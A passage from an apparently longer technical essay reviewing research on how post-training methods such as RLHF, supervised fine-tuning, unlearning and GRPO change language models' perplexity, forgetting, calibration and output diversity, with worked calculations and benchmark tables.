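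Perplexity does much better as a measure of forgetting when the models compared are at the same stage of training, which removes the effect of general progress. Liao and colleagues trained six versions of GPT-2 on A and B shuffled together, with different schedules for revisiting earlier text. Perplexity on passages with names and M_ex ranked the six almost identically, with only two closely scored versions swapping places. The version with the lowest perplexity, which had just trained on the test passages, also recalled the most names. The disagreement in the main experiment may therefore come less from perplexity itself than from tracking one model as it improves. A name the model no longer produces may still be in its weights, since some lost facts return with little or no retraining.

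### Rising perplexity and a steady share of correct tokens

*Memorization Without Overfitting* (Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite disagreement in an older experiment. The researchers repeatedly trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on the same set of Wikipedia articles. At some point they trained the model once on the entire validation set, as a batch of new text, and then continued with the old articles. They then tracked the share of the batch's tokens for which the model's top choice was correct.

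That share fell quickly, then leveled off at what Tirumala and colleagues call the forgetting baseline, which was higher in larger models. Perplexity on the batch kept rising throughout. The share can stay level while perplexity rises because it depends only on which token the model ranks first. The researchers conclude that the model was becoming less confident in its exact predictions.

Overconfidence would explain the rise in loss equally well. Suppose that the model's top choice is correct for 60 percent of tokens throughout, and that it gives the correct token a probability of 0.8 in those cases and 0.05 in the others. The loss is 1.33 nats. If the model loses confidence and the 0.8 falls to 0.6, the loss rises to 1.50. If it becomes overconfident instead, and the 0.8 rises to 0.9 while the 0.05 falls to 0.01, the loss rises to 1.91. Overconfidence is plausible here because the models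 kept repeating the same articles, and perplexity on unfamiliar text normally rises once a model overfits. A batch seen only once, long before, was nearly unfamiliar. Plotting the probabilities separately for correctly and incorrectly predicted tokens would show which explanation is right.

The steady share is also weak evidence of memory. A model that had never seen the batch would still predict many of its tokens, such as the "of" in "one of the". Larger models do this better, which could by itself explain why their baselines were higher. To measure how much the model remembered from the single exposure, one would have to subtract the score of an otherwise identical model that never saw the batch.

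### A case of agreement

Perplexity and recall agreed in a recent study of unlearning, which is further training that deliberately removes chosen knowledge, for instance to protect privacy. Researchers need to know what else this training damages. In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) used three methods to make two assistant models unlearn 100 different sets of 50 Wikipedia passages. They measured the damage as the ratio of perplexity after unlearning to perplexity before. For one combination of model and method, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with gradient ascent, they also wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages and had the model answer them from memory.

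| Passages tested | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The unlearned passages | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% | 9.3 |
| Others on the same topic | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% | 3.6 |
| Passages on other topics | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.9 |

(The last drop presumably comes from unrounded scores.) Perplexity and accuracy rank the damage in the same order, although three items would match by chance one time in six. The two measures agree less well on the size of the damage. The perplexity ratios correspond to rises in loss of about 1.60, 1.25 and 0.84 nats. The rise in loss is about a fifth smaller on other passages on the same topic than on the unlearned passages, but the drop in accuracy is three-fifths smaller. On unrelated topics, perplexity more than doubled while accuracy fell only three points, which means that much of the extra loss there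 did not involve the answers to the questions.

Two features of the experiment favored agreement. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by lowering the probability the model gives to the chosen passages, so no general improvement could mask the damage. The questions also came from the kind of text on which Su and colleagues measured perplexity, so the two measures did not differ in coverage. Su and colleagues also found that damage was weaker on more distant topics, whereas Jin and Ren found almost no link between damage and similarity. The two results may be compatible, because Su and colleagues compared averages over whole sets of passages after deliberate damage, while Jin and Ren compared single documents after ordinary fine-tuning.

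Su and colleagues caution that a model's perplexity can stay the same while its factual answers, refusals or calibration change, and they did not test refusals. They also did not give the question-answering test to models trained with the two gentler unlearning methods, which raised perplexity on the chosen passages by a factor of only 1.05 to 1.65. The customer-service model's perplexity rose by a factor of 1.2, which is within the range where they did not check perplexity against answers.

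## Chat models that predict text worse and score better

Developers turn base models into chat assistants to improve them, and users mostly prefer the result, but this training also raises perplexity on ordinary text. *BehaviorBox* (2025) measured perplexity per word on Dolma, an open collection of web pages, code, scientific papers, books and encyclopedia articles. Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 9.86, and its chat version had 13.91. OLMo 2 7B's perplexity rose from 9.80 to 12.76 after preference optimization. These are increases in loss of 0.34 and 0.26 nats per word. In both families, the base model with 13 billion parameters had a loss only about 0.11 nats lower than the one with 7 billion, so chat training raised loss two to three times as much as nearly doubling the model's size lowered it.

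The chat models predicted some kinds of text better, even though they did worse on average. *BehaviorBox* also searched for groups of words on which the two versions' predictions clearly differed. Of the 26 groups it found for Llama 2, the chat version predicted 17 better. This count weights rare and common groups equally, so it doesn't mean that the chat version improved on most text. The base model did better on source attributions and archival formatting, while the chat version did better on various narrative styles and web markup. In both families, the tuned models seemed better at conversational phrases.

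Perplexity also predicts benchmark scores poorly after post-training. *EvoLM* (2025) compared many post-trained models and found correlations close to zero between their perplexity on held-out text and their accuracy on several benchmarks.

### Higher perplexity even on conversations

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compares Llama 2 with two assistants built on it, Llama 2 Chat and Tulu 2, and the first OLMo with its own tuned version. All three assistants were trained on preferences between replies, which came from people for Llama 2 Chat and from GPT-4 for Tulu 2 and the tuned OLMo. The paper nevertheless groups all three under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The nine test collections included Wikipedia, web pages and scientific papers, as well as news and papers published after the models were developed. One collection contained instructions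 with answers, and three contained conversations with chat assistants.

The tuned models had consistently higher perplexity than their base models. This is unsurprising on web pages, since assistants are no longer trained to continue them. But perplexity also rose on the instructions and conversations, so the difference in format between chats and web pages can't fully explain the increase.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned both the base and the tuned models on the training portion of each collection, but the tuned models remained worse at predicting the text. Some abilities return after brief retraining, but this one evidently didn't return easily enough for the tuned models to catch up with the base models, which also improved. The result doesn't show that the information was gone from the weights, because the tuned models might have caught up with longer training.

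### The alignment tax

Human feedback also lowered benchmark scores in an earlier case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI made from GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote sample replies and ranked the models' outputs. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to write replies that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's replies to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time.

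However, reinforcement learning made the model worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, a decline that Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. To counter it, they alternated the reinforcement learning with updates on pretraining text. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt contained worked examples.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with pretraining updates |
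|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| TruthfulQA (true and informative answers) | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |

With the remedy, training maximized

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ].

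Here x is a customer's prompt, y is the model's reply and r is the reward. π is the model in training, π₀ is the same model before reinforcement learning, and z is a piece of pretraining text. The term with β penalizes KL divergence from π₀. The last term is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed, so maximizing it keeps that loss low. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, and used eight pretraining examples for every reply. This doubled the training time but hardly changed the contractors' preferences.

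A stronger KL penalty did not work as well as pretraining updates. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty's coefficient, β, to 100 times its usual value, with GPT-3 as the reference model, and scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still did not fully recover. This is probably because the penalty applies only to the model's replies to customers' prompts and does nothing directly to preserve its predictions on other text. Pretraining updates also needed enough examples. With four per reply instead of eight, the loss on pretraining text often rose throughout training.

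Part of the tax probably came from a change in answer style. DROP and SQuADv2 score word overlap between the model's answer and a short correct one, so a correct but wordy answer loses points. The model with only supervised fine-tuning matched GPT-3 on DROP when the prompt contained worked examples, but without them it scored 15.8 and GPT-3 scored 27.5. It seems to have kept the skill but changed its default way of answering. The pretraining updates did little to reverse this change, since the model that received them scored 15.2 without examples. Style is a weaker explanation for the model that had reinforcement learning without the updates, because it did worse than GPT-3 even with examples.

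### Why preference training narrows the output

The formula for InstructGPT also explains why a tuned model might predict conversations badly. The reward model expresses preferences as log odds. If 55 of 100 contractors would prefer reply A to reply B, the difference in reward is log(55/45), or 0.20. Without the pretraining term, the formula is at its maximum when the model multiplies the starting probability of each reply by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. The odds of A over B therefore grow by a factor of

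exp(0.20 / 0.02) ≈ 23,000.

If the two replies were equally likely at first, the model would now produce A almost every time, even though 45 of the 100 contractors preferred B. Real training stops well short of this maximum, but it also shifts probability toward replies like A. A collection of conversations contains replies like both A and B, and the model's loss rises on those like B.

Tomihari (2026) proposes another cause in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*. A model scores each possible next token by comparing it with an internal vector that represents the context. In the two models Tomihari examined, the vectors for different contexts pointed in similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66 (identical directions would give 1). Rewarding a token in one context therefore tends to raise its score in others. Tomihari argues that positive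 rewards increase a model's confidence because it mostly samples tokens it already scores highly.

That argument depends on unequal rewards. Suppose a model chooses A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, and both earn the same reward. In suitable units, each sample of A raises A's score by 0.3 and each sample of B lowers it by 0.7, so the average change is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. The model can still become more confident if A earns slightly more than B, or by luck when there are few samples. In Tomihari's experiments, the model's output became more concentrated during reinforcement learning.

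### Anchor spans

Li and colleagues found the concentration mainly in text that the tuned models had written themselves. On that text, the tuned models gave the most probable token an average probability of nearly 0.9. For base models, the average was well below 0.7 on both human text and their own. On human text, the tuned models gave a non-negligible probability (above one in 100 million) to slightly more tokens than the base models did.

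The difference between 0.9 and 0.7 grows over a longer passage. If every token had the average probability, a model would pick its top choice for ten tokens in a row 35 percent of the time at 0.9 and 3 percent of the time at 0.7. At 0.9, separate replies to the same prompt should therefore share long stretches of text.

To test this, Li and colleagues collected 100 replies to each of 80 prompts. They restricted the base models' sampling more tightly so that both kinds of model used about the same variety of short word sequences. Even so, the most common ten-token sequence for a prompt appeared, on average, in 60 percent of the tuned models' replies. They then lined up the replies with a program that biologists use to compare DNA and protein sequences. They define an anchor span as a passage of at least 30 characters that appears at the same aligned position in at least 20 percent of the replies.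 When asked to explain gene editing, the tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 produced several such spans in the same order, with varying text between them, while the base model produced none.

Li and colleagues compare the spans to a bullet-point outline inside the answer, which gives the model familiar points to write toward. Long answers need something like this because the risk of error grows with each token. If each token has a 0.1 percent chance of taking the answer off course, a 500-token answer goes wrong 39 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if the chance is 0.01 percent. The risk is greater for a base model because one incoherent token can make further incoherent tokens more likely.

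The evidence that the spans serve as an outline is indirect. Probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations, predicted the tuned model's upcoming tokens better than the base model's. But the tuned model's text is easier to predict anyway, and the test covered only the next few tokens. The spans might also be stock phrases that earned high rewards. One could test whether they help by preventing the model from using them and checking whether its long answers get worse.

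Li and colleagues suggest that a model of limited size must trade off predicting arbitrary text against acting coherently, because good prediction spreads probability over many possible continuations, while coherent action requires committing to a few. InstructGPT is some evidence that the trade-off can be mild, since adding pretraining updates during fine-tuning recovered most of the lost benchmark performance with little effect on how often people preferred the model's answers. A model could also learn to spread its probability widely when predicting documents and concentrate it on fewer continuations in chats.

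### Less varied answers

Newer models show the same narrowing. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measured the effective number of plausible next tokens, calculated as the exponential of the average entropy. Post-training reduced this number by a factor of two to five overall. At the beginning of a reply, it fell from as many as 12 to 1.2. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), the tuned version of Llama 3 8B gave better replies than its base model, but fewer of them differed in meaning.

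Supervised fine-tuning already causes much of the change. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) compared how OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 models replied to 100 prompts at successive stages of training. The replies were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference optimization. With suitable prompts, base models also gave similar replies, so the study concludes that fine-tuning amplifies this tendency rather than creating it.

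Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to choose options at random with stated probabilities, then measured the total variation distance between the distribution of choices and the target. For OLMo 2, the average distance was 0.24 in the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference optimization and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Further training does not always increase the distance. For Qwen2.5, it was 0.20 in the base model, 0.17 in a version trained on trillions of additional tokens without instructions, and 0.54 in the instruction-tuned version.

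Variety in a model's answers matters on benchmarks that allow many attempts at each problem. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reviews findings that supervised fine-tuning makes a model more likely to solve a reasoning problem in a single attempt, but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. A benchmark that allows only one attempt shows only the improvement.

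### Knowledge, calibration or spread

A rise in perplexity could mean that the chat models lost knowledge of text, became badly calibrated or simply stopped spreading their probability over several continuations. Li and colleagues found that probes on the base model's activations predicted the tuned model's text better than probes on the tuned model's activations predicted the base model's text. This result seems to favor a loss of knowledge, and they take it as a sign that the tuned model contains only a subset of the base model's information.

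Sharpening alone would produce the same asymmetry. If tuning sharpens a 70/30 split between two options to 97/3, both models still have the same top choice, but that choice matches 97 percent of the tuned model's text and only 70 percent of the base model's.

A fairer test has both models predict the same human text and ignores how confident they are. Li and colleagues ran one on story passages whose last word the model must guess, and counted how many wrong tokens it ranked above the right one. With chat training, the average count rose from 7.6 to 10.0 in the smaller Llama 2 and from 6.2 to 8.6 in the larger. Chat training therefore did more than sharpen every prediction equally, which would have left the rankings unchanged. The share of exactly correct guesses fell from 68 to 57 percent in the smaller model, but only from 68 to 66 percent in the larger. The larger model's rankings probably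 got worse mainly on words it would have missed anyway.

Calibration also suffers. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but that post-training could break this calibration. However, base models became underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned step by step first. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), Llama 2's chat version varied its answers more with the wording of a question than the base model did. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that calibration can get worse even as accuracy improves. It attributes this partly to benchmarks, most of which reward confident guessing because they give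 zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know".

Some evidence suggests that knowledge of the alternatives survives. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose A with 70 percent probability and B with 30 percent, it chose A in all 200 attempts, but it gave the right probabilities when asked to describe them. This is weak evidence, because the prompt had already stated the probabilities. Survey questions were a harder test, and asking the model directly for the distribution of people's answers roughly halved the error compared with pooling the replies of simulated respondents. In practice, sampling at a higher temperature would not bring the alternatives back. In some of the random-choice tasks, the scores of the top two options were 14 nats apart, so a 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17, but the interface allowed at most 2.

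The narrowing also seems to depend on how a reply begins. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, giving a base model an assistant-like opening such as "Sure" reduced its number of plausible next tokens much as post-training did. InstructGPT shows a related pattern, in which pretraining updates restored the spread of probability on plain text but not after an instruction. Ouyang and colleagues measured how evenly their largest models divided probability between paired sentences that differ in a stereotyped detail, on a scale where 1 is an even split. On one set, GPT-3 scored 0.41, the model with supervised fine-tuning 0.24 and the model with pretraining updates 0.41. When an instruction to be respectful came first, GPT-3 scored 0.36 and the model with pretraining updates 0.24.

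Post-training can also change how well a model uses what it represents internally. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes on the models' activations could tell the two apart well, but the models could not do so in their answers, and on average post-training made those answers worse. On a second task, judging whether negated statements were true, the probes were nearly perfect, but several base models answered badly, and post-training corrected them. Measuring loss on the texts would not have revealed either change.

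## Reinforcement learning that spares benchmark scores

Reinforcement learning lowered InstructGPT's benchmark scores until OpenAI mixed in pretraining updates. Newer studies find that it can leave such scores almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning on the same task lowers them. These studies use a simpler reward. A program checks the model's final answer, for example to a math problem, and gives 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, so they don't need a reward model to predict what people like. Most of the studies use an algorithm called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and training makes the better-than-average answers more likely and the rest less likely. This is on-policy training, because the model learns from answers it has just written.

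### Equal skill, unequal forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter assistant, on math problems, chemistry questions or software tool use. For each task they trained dozens of copies with different settings, some by reinforcement learning and some by supervised fine-tuning. The supervised copies learned from solutions written by DeepSeek R1 for math and by GPT-4o for chemistry.

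The experiments measured forgetting as a drop in accuracy on six benchmarks unrelated to the new task. These cover everyday reasoning (HellaSwag and Winogrande), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), academic knowledge (MMLU), instruction following (IFEval) and programming (HumanEval). The scores hardly changed as the model got better at the new task through reinforcement learning, but they fell with supervised fine-tuning. The fall was steepest after math training, where even a small gain in math came with a sharp drop on the benchmarks.

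In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen assistants with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They then tested it on the other two tasks, as well as a math benchmark and two safety datasets. The supervised models learned from answers by a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The table gives the larger models' results in percentage points, where a negative drop is an improvement.

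| Model | Trained on | Supervised: gain on the task | Supervised: drop elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain on the task | Reinforcement learning: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
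| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The drops after supervised training are very large for two passes over about 10,000 examples, and they may be due as much to training on a single narrow task as to supervised learning in general. Developers who fine-tune an assistant for release usually mix many kinds of data. In a test on the smaller models, a lower learning rate (which makes each training step smaller) also reduced forgetting, but the models then learned less of the new task, even with more training.

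Chen and colleagues also ran AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares a model's replies to ordinary requests with GPT-4's. The 8-billion-parameter Llama won 41.6 percent of comparisons before training. After reinforcement learning it won between 41 and 43 percent, whichever task it was trained on. After supervised training it won 23.5 percent when the task was IFEval, 11.6 percent when it was MMLU and none when it was Countdown. This is the broadest test of conversation in either study, and its results agree with those of the benchmarks. However, a win rate measures how good the replies are, so it could stay the same while the advice in them changed.

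### Why on-policy updates stay close

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model. A task usually has many solutions that earn full reward, and they argue that on-policy training tends to find one close to the starting model.

Let p be the starting model's distribution over whole answers to a problem. Suppose that the model samples from p and keeps only the correct answers. The answers it keeps follow a new distribution q, in which every correct answer has its old probability divided by the total probability of correct answers. Among all distributions that contain only correct answers, q has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model, and its size depends only on how often the starting model was right:

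KL(q ‖ p) = −log p(correct)

If the model solved the problem 40 percent of the time, the divergence is −log 0.4, or 0.92 nats for the whole answer, whatever its length. Supervised training on another model's solution can move the model much further. If the starting model has a loss of 0.5 nats per token on a 500-token solution, a model that learned to give only that solution would have a divergence of 250 nats. This is an extreme case, since supervised training rarely makes a model recite one text, but it shows why the source of the answers matters.

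Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised training by making wrong answers less likely. To find out which difference matters, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry task. Two were on-policy, meaning they trained the model on its own answers, and two used answers from outside the model. In each pair, one method used both right and wrong answers and the other used only right ones. The on-policy methods gave similar results whether or not they used wrong answers, and both changed the model less than the other two. Chen and colleagues also concluded that on-policy data makes the difference, after removing other parts of the algorithm. Models trained with GRPO forgot about as little without its KL divergence penalty as with it, except for Llama models trained on IFEval.

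The oracle experiment tests the explanation more directly. Shenfeld and colleagues built a small image task in which a network sees a handwritten digit and may answer with any digit of the same parity, so any even digit is correct for a picture of a 4. They first trained the network on this task and on recognizing clothing. Then they trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

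Suppose that any even digit counts as a correct label for a picture of a 4, and that the starting network gives each even digit a probability of 0.18 and each odd digit 0.02. Supervised labels that map every even digit to 0 are correct, but a network that learned them would be −log 0.18 = 1.71 nats from where it started. The closest correct distribution gives each even digit a probability of 0.2 and is only 0.11 nats away. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated this closest distribution for every picture and sampled labels from it. A network trained on those labels with ordinary supervised learning forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't protect against forgetting in a way that supervised training can't, and supervised training does as well or better when its examples are close enough to what the model would already have produced.

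### KL divergence as a predictor

In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against the KL divergence from the starting network, averaged over pictures from the new task. A single quadratic curve for all the methods explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The size of the change in the weights explained 34 to 58 percent, depending on how they measured it. In the language models, the KL curve explained 71 percent.

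It is odd that this works, since nothing in an average over prompts from the new task connects it to clothing or to MMLU. The connection must run through the shared weights, but Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot explain how. Also, the theoretical result about correct answers is for KL(q ‖ p), while the best predictor in the experiments was KL(p ‖ q), which would be infinite if the trained model gave zero probability to a wrong answer that the starting model sometimes gave. The difference may not matter much in practice, since KL(q ‖ p) explained 93 percent of the variation in the digit task.

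Chen and colleagues tested the prediction on their own models and found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, so a straight-line fit explains about 27 percent of the variation. In their figures for the two smallest models, reinforcement learning always had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting for a given model and task. But of two kinds of supervised training, the one with the larger divergence caused less forgetting in four of six cases. Divergence predicts forgetting even less well across tasks. A Qwen model had a divergence of 3.0 after supervised training on MMLU and lost 14 points on other tasks, while a Llama model had a divergence of 70.6 after reinforcement learning on Countdown and lost none. A developer could probably use KL divergence to compare training methods on one task, but not to set a safe limit for all tasks.

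One of those two kinds of supervised training is hard to reconcile with the theory. Chen and colleagues had the starting model write five answers to each problem, then trained it on the correct ones. These answers come from the distribution closest to the starting model, so training on them should barely have changed it. Yet the smallest Llama lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training this way on MMLU, compared with 0.3 after reinforcement learning. Five samples are probably too few to represent the distribution, and the model could learn their exact wording over two passes. When Chen and colleagues had the model write new answers at the start of each pass, most of the forgetting disappeared.

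Shenfeld and colleagues also made one measurement on ordinary text, comparing which random Wikipedia paragraphs the models represented similarly to one another before and after training. On a scale where 1 means no change, a model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and an equally skilled supervised model scored 0.56. This supports the benchmark results because it does not depend on answer formats. But a model can keep its representations and use them differently, as Laubrock's models did, and this measurement would not detect that change.

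### Counting the answers that flip

Both studies measured forgetting by average accuracy, which hides losses when gains offset them. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count individual questions instead, arguing that knowing one American president does not make up for forgetting another. A question counts as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before training and incorrectly afterward. They call the opposite change backward transfer.

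Some flips are only luck, since a model that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time. Let a and b be the accuracy before and after training, k the number of options and F the share of questions that flipped from right to wrong. The corrected figure is

F_true = F − [(1 − a) / (k − 1)] × (1 − b),

or zero if the result is negative. The part in square brackets estimates the share of questions that the model got right by luck before training. With four options there are three ways to guess wrong for each way to guess right, so lucky answers should be a third as common as wrong ones. Multiplying by 1 − b gives the share of questions on which the model guessed right before and was wrong afterward.

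Suppose that the customer-service model's exam had 1,000 questions with four options each, and that its score stayed at 70 percent after training while 120 answers changed from right to wrong and 120 from wrong to right. Raw forgetting is 12 percent. The correction is (0.30 / 3) × 0.30 = 0.03, so corrected forgetting and corrected gain are both 9 percent. By the same reasoning, 10 percent of the answers were lucky guesses before training, so 60 percent reflected knowledge. The model lost 9 of those 60 points, or 15 percent of that knowledge.

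The correction is probably too small, however, because it assumes that guesses before and after training are independent. A model will often not know the answers to the same questions both times. If it knew the same 60 percent throughout and guessed on the other 40, then 40 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 7.5 percent of the answers would flip from right to wrong by chance. The formula subtracts only 3 percent, so it would report 4.5 percent forgetting when the model had forgotten nothing. Harmon and colleagues also sample the models' answers at a temperature of 0.6, so a model that gives two options similar probabilities may switch between them even if training hasn't changed it. They recommend repeating the test with several random seeds. Testing the starting model twice and counting the flips between the two runs would give a baseline that needs no assumptions about guessing.

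They also caution that a flip may show only that the prompt failed to draw the knowledge out of the new model. Base models received a few worked examples to teach them the format, while assistants received an instruction to reason step by step, so the change in prompt may have caused some of the flips.

### Forgetting by stage and subject

Harmon and colleagues applied this count to nearly 30 pairs of models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on 12 benchmarks that they divided into about 100 parts. They call corrected forgetting low if it affects less than 10 percent of the questions, moderate if it affects between 10 and 20 percent, and high if it affects more than 20 percent.

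| Kind of training | Forgetting | Gains |
|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on code or math | Low to moderate in all subjects, more in the math models | Small |
| Instruction tuning of a base model | Low to moderate, with spikes in culture and knowledge | Substantial in math |
| Reasoning training of a base model | Mostly low, but moderate in knowledge and high in culture | Large in math and logic |
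| Reasoning training of an assistant on little data | Low | Small, except in math with written answers |
| Reasoning training of an assistant on much data | From low to high, depending on the model | Mixed |

Larger models generally forgot less. Harmon and colleagues found much less forgetting overall than earlier experiments had led them to expect, and they infer that those experiments do not resemble how developers train models. This supports the suspicion that the drops of 30 points or more after supervised training in *Retaining by Doing* are unusual.

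The spikes are more relevant to human dispositions than the rest of the table, because knowledge of customs is part of what a model learns from people's writing. But a culture question with a right answer tests whether the model knows a custom, and a model may know one without following it in its own advice. It is also unclear why models forget culture most. Facts about particular customs may be rare in post-training data, so post-training doesn't reinforce them, whereas math appears in almost every recent training mixture. Training otherwise identical models with and without cultural material could test this explanation.

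Some of the measured forgetting was a change in how models presented their answers. Models trained heavily on programming wrapped their answers in code, or gave a number when the question asked for an option's letter. Harmon and colleagues used another language model as a judge to recognize such answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, whose training included GRPO, forgot a good deal in many subjects, mainly because it followed the prompt poorly and sometimes wrote random text in several languages.

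That model fits poorly with the claim that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting. Harmon and colleagues did not report the two training methods separately, because forgetting looked similar under both. This does not refute the controlled experiments, in which the models trained on the same prompts and differed only in method. Released models also differ in their data, length of training and earlier training stages, and many went through both kinds of training. Intellect-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, forgot almost nothing, but it also gained almost nothing on the math it trained for, so it may have changed very little. Harmon and colleagues' result does show that developers can't reliably predict what a finished model has kept just from knowing that it was trained with reinforcement learning.

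### Solutions that become less likely

A model can also lose some of its ways of solving a problem, which a benchmark that allows one attempt per problem may not show. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) looked for such losses by tracking the probabilities of solutions that the starting model had written. They used GRPO to train two Qwen2.5-Math models and a small Llama assistant on about 40,000 math problems.

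The solutions, including the correct ones, steadily lost probability during training, while the trained model's new answers became increasingly typical of the starting model. Sharpening would produce both changes.

Because the starting model wrote these solutions, the average rise in loss on them is KL(p ‖ q), the divergence that best predicted forgetting in *RL's Razor*. The two papers therefore describe the same change in the model. Shenfeld and colleagues show that reinforcement learning causes less of this change than supervised training does, and Nguyen and colleagues show that it still occurs and continues as training goes on.

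After reinforcement learning, benchmark scores also usually moved in opposite directions depending on how many attempts the model got at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Across three models and four math benchmarks, Pass@1 rose in all 12 combinations, while the score with a few hundred attempts or more fell in 10. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen's score rose from 11.6 to 29.4 percent with one attempt but fell from 66.9 to 60.7 percent with 256. In the run that Nguyen and colleagues describe in detail, the average Pass@256 dropped below the starting model's only after about 300 training steps, so a shorter experiment would have missed the loss.

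According to the theory in *RL's Razor*, correct solutions should have become more likely, because the closest fully correct distribution raises the probability of each by the same factor. The theory assumes that each training step fits the model completely, or almost completely, to the answers kept. Real training moves the model only slightly in that direction at each step, which favors common answers.

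Suppose that a model gives a common correct answer 60 percent of the time, a rarer correct answer 10 percent and a wrong one 30 percent. Refitting would raise the correct answers to 86 and 14 percent. In the simplest model of a training step, each answer has its own score, which changes on average by its probability times the difference between its reward and the mean reward. The mean reward here is 0.7, so the changes, in units of the step size, are

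- 0.6 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.18 for the common correct answer,
- 0.1 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.03 for the rarer correct answer,
- 0.3 × (0 − 0.7) = −0.21 for the wrong answer.

Because probabilities must sum to one, an answer becomes more likely only if its score rises by more than the probability-weighted average change, which here is 0.6 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.03 − 0.3 × 0.21 = 0.048. The rarer correct answer's score rises by only 0.03, so that answer becomes less likely even though it earned the full reward. This happens because there is also a wrong answer. In the earlier example with Tomihari's argument, which had only two answers with equal rewards, the average change was zero.

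Training on one problem also affects others. For a small step, the change in the log probability of answer y′ to problem x′ is approximately

Δ log π(y′ | x′) ≈ η × K × A,

where η is the step size, A is how much better than average the trained answer was, and K measures how similarly the two answers depend on the weights (it is the dot product of their gradients). If K is negative, rewarding one answer lowers the probability of the other. Nguyen and colleagues found that correct solutions to other problems increasingly lost probability in this way, and that the loss went together with the decline in scores over many attempts. The formula would apply equally to a sentence in a novel or a piece of advice, but they measured only math, so their experiments do not show how much ordinary text loses.

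The loss was visible in one case, the Qwen models, which could solve problems by writing code or by reasoning in words. Reasoning in words worked better on the training problems, and during training the models almost stopped writing code, even on Minerva, where code had been more accurate at first. This resembles the loss of variety in chat models' replies, except that here the models lost a method that worked.

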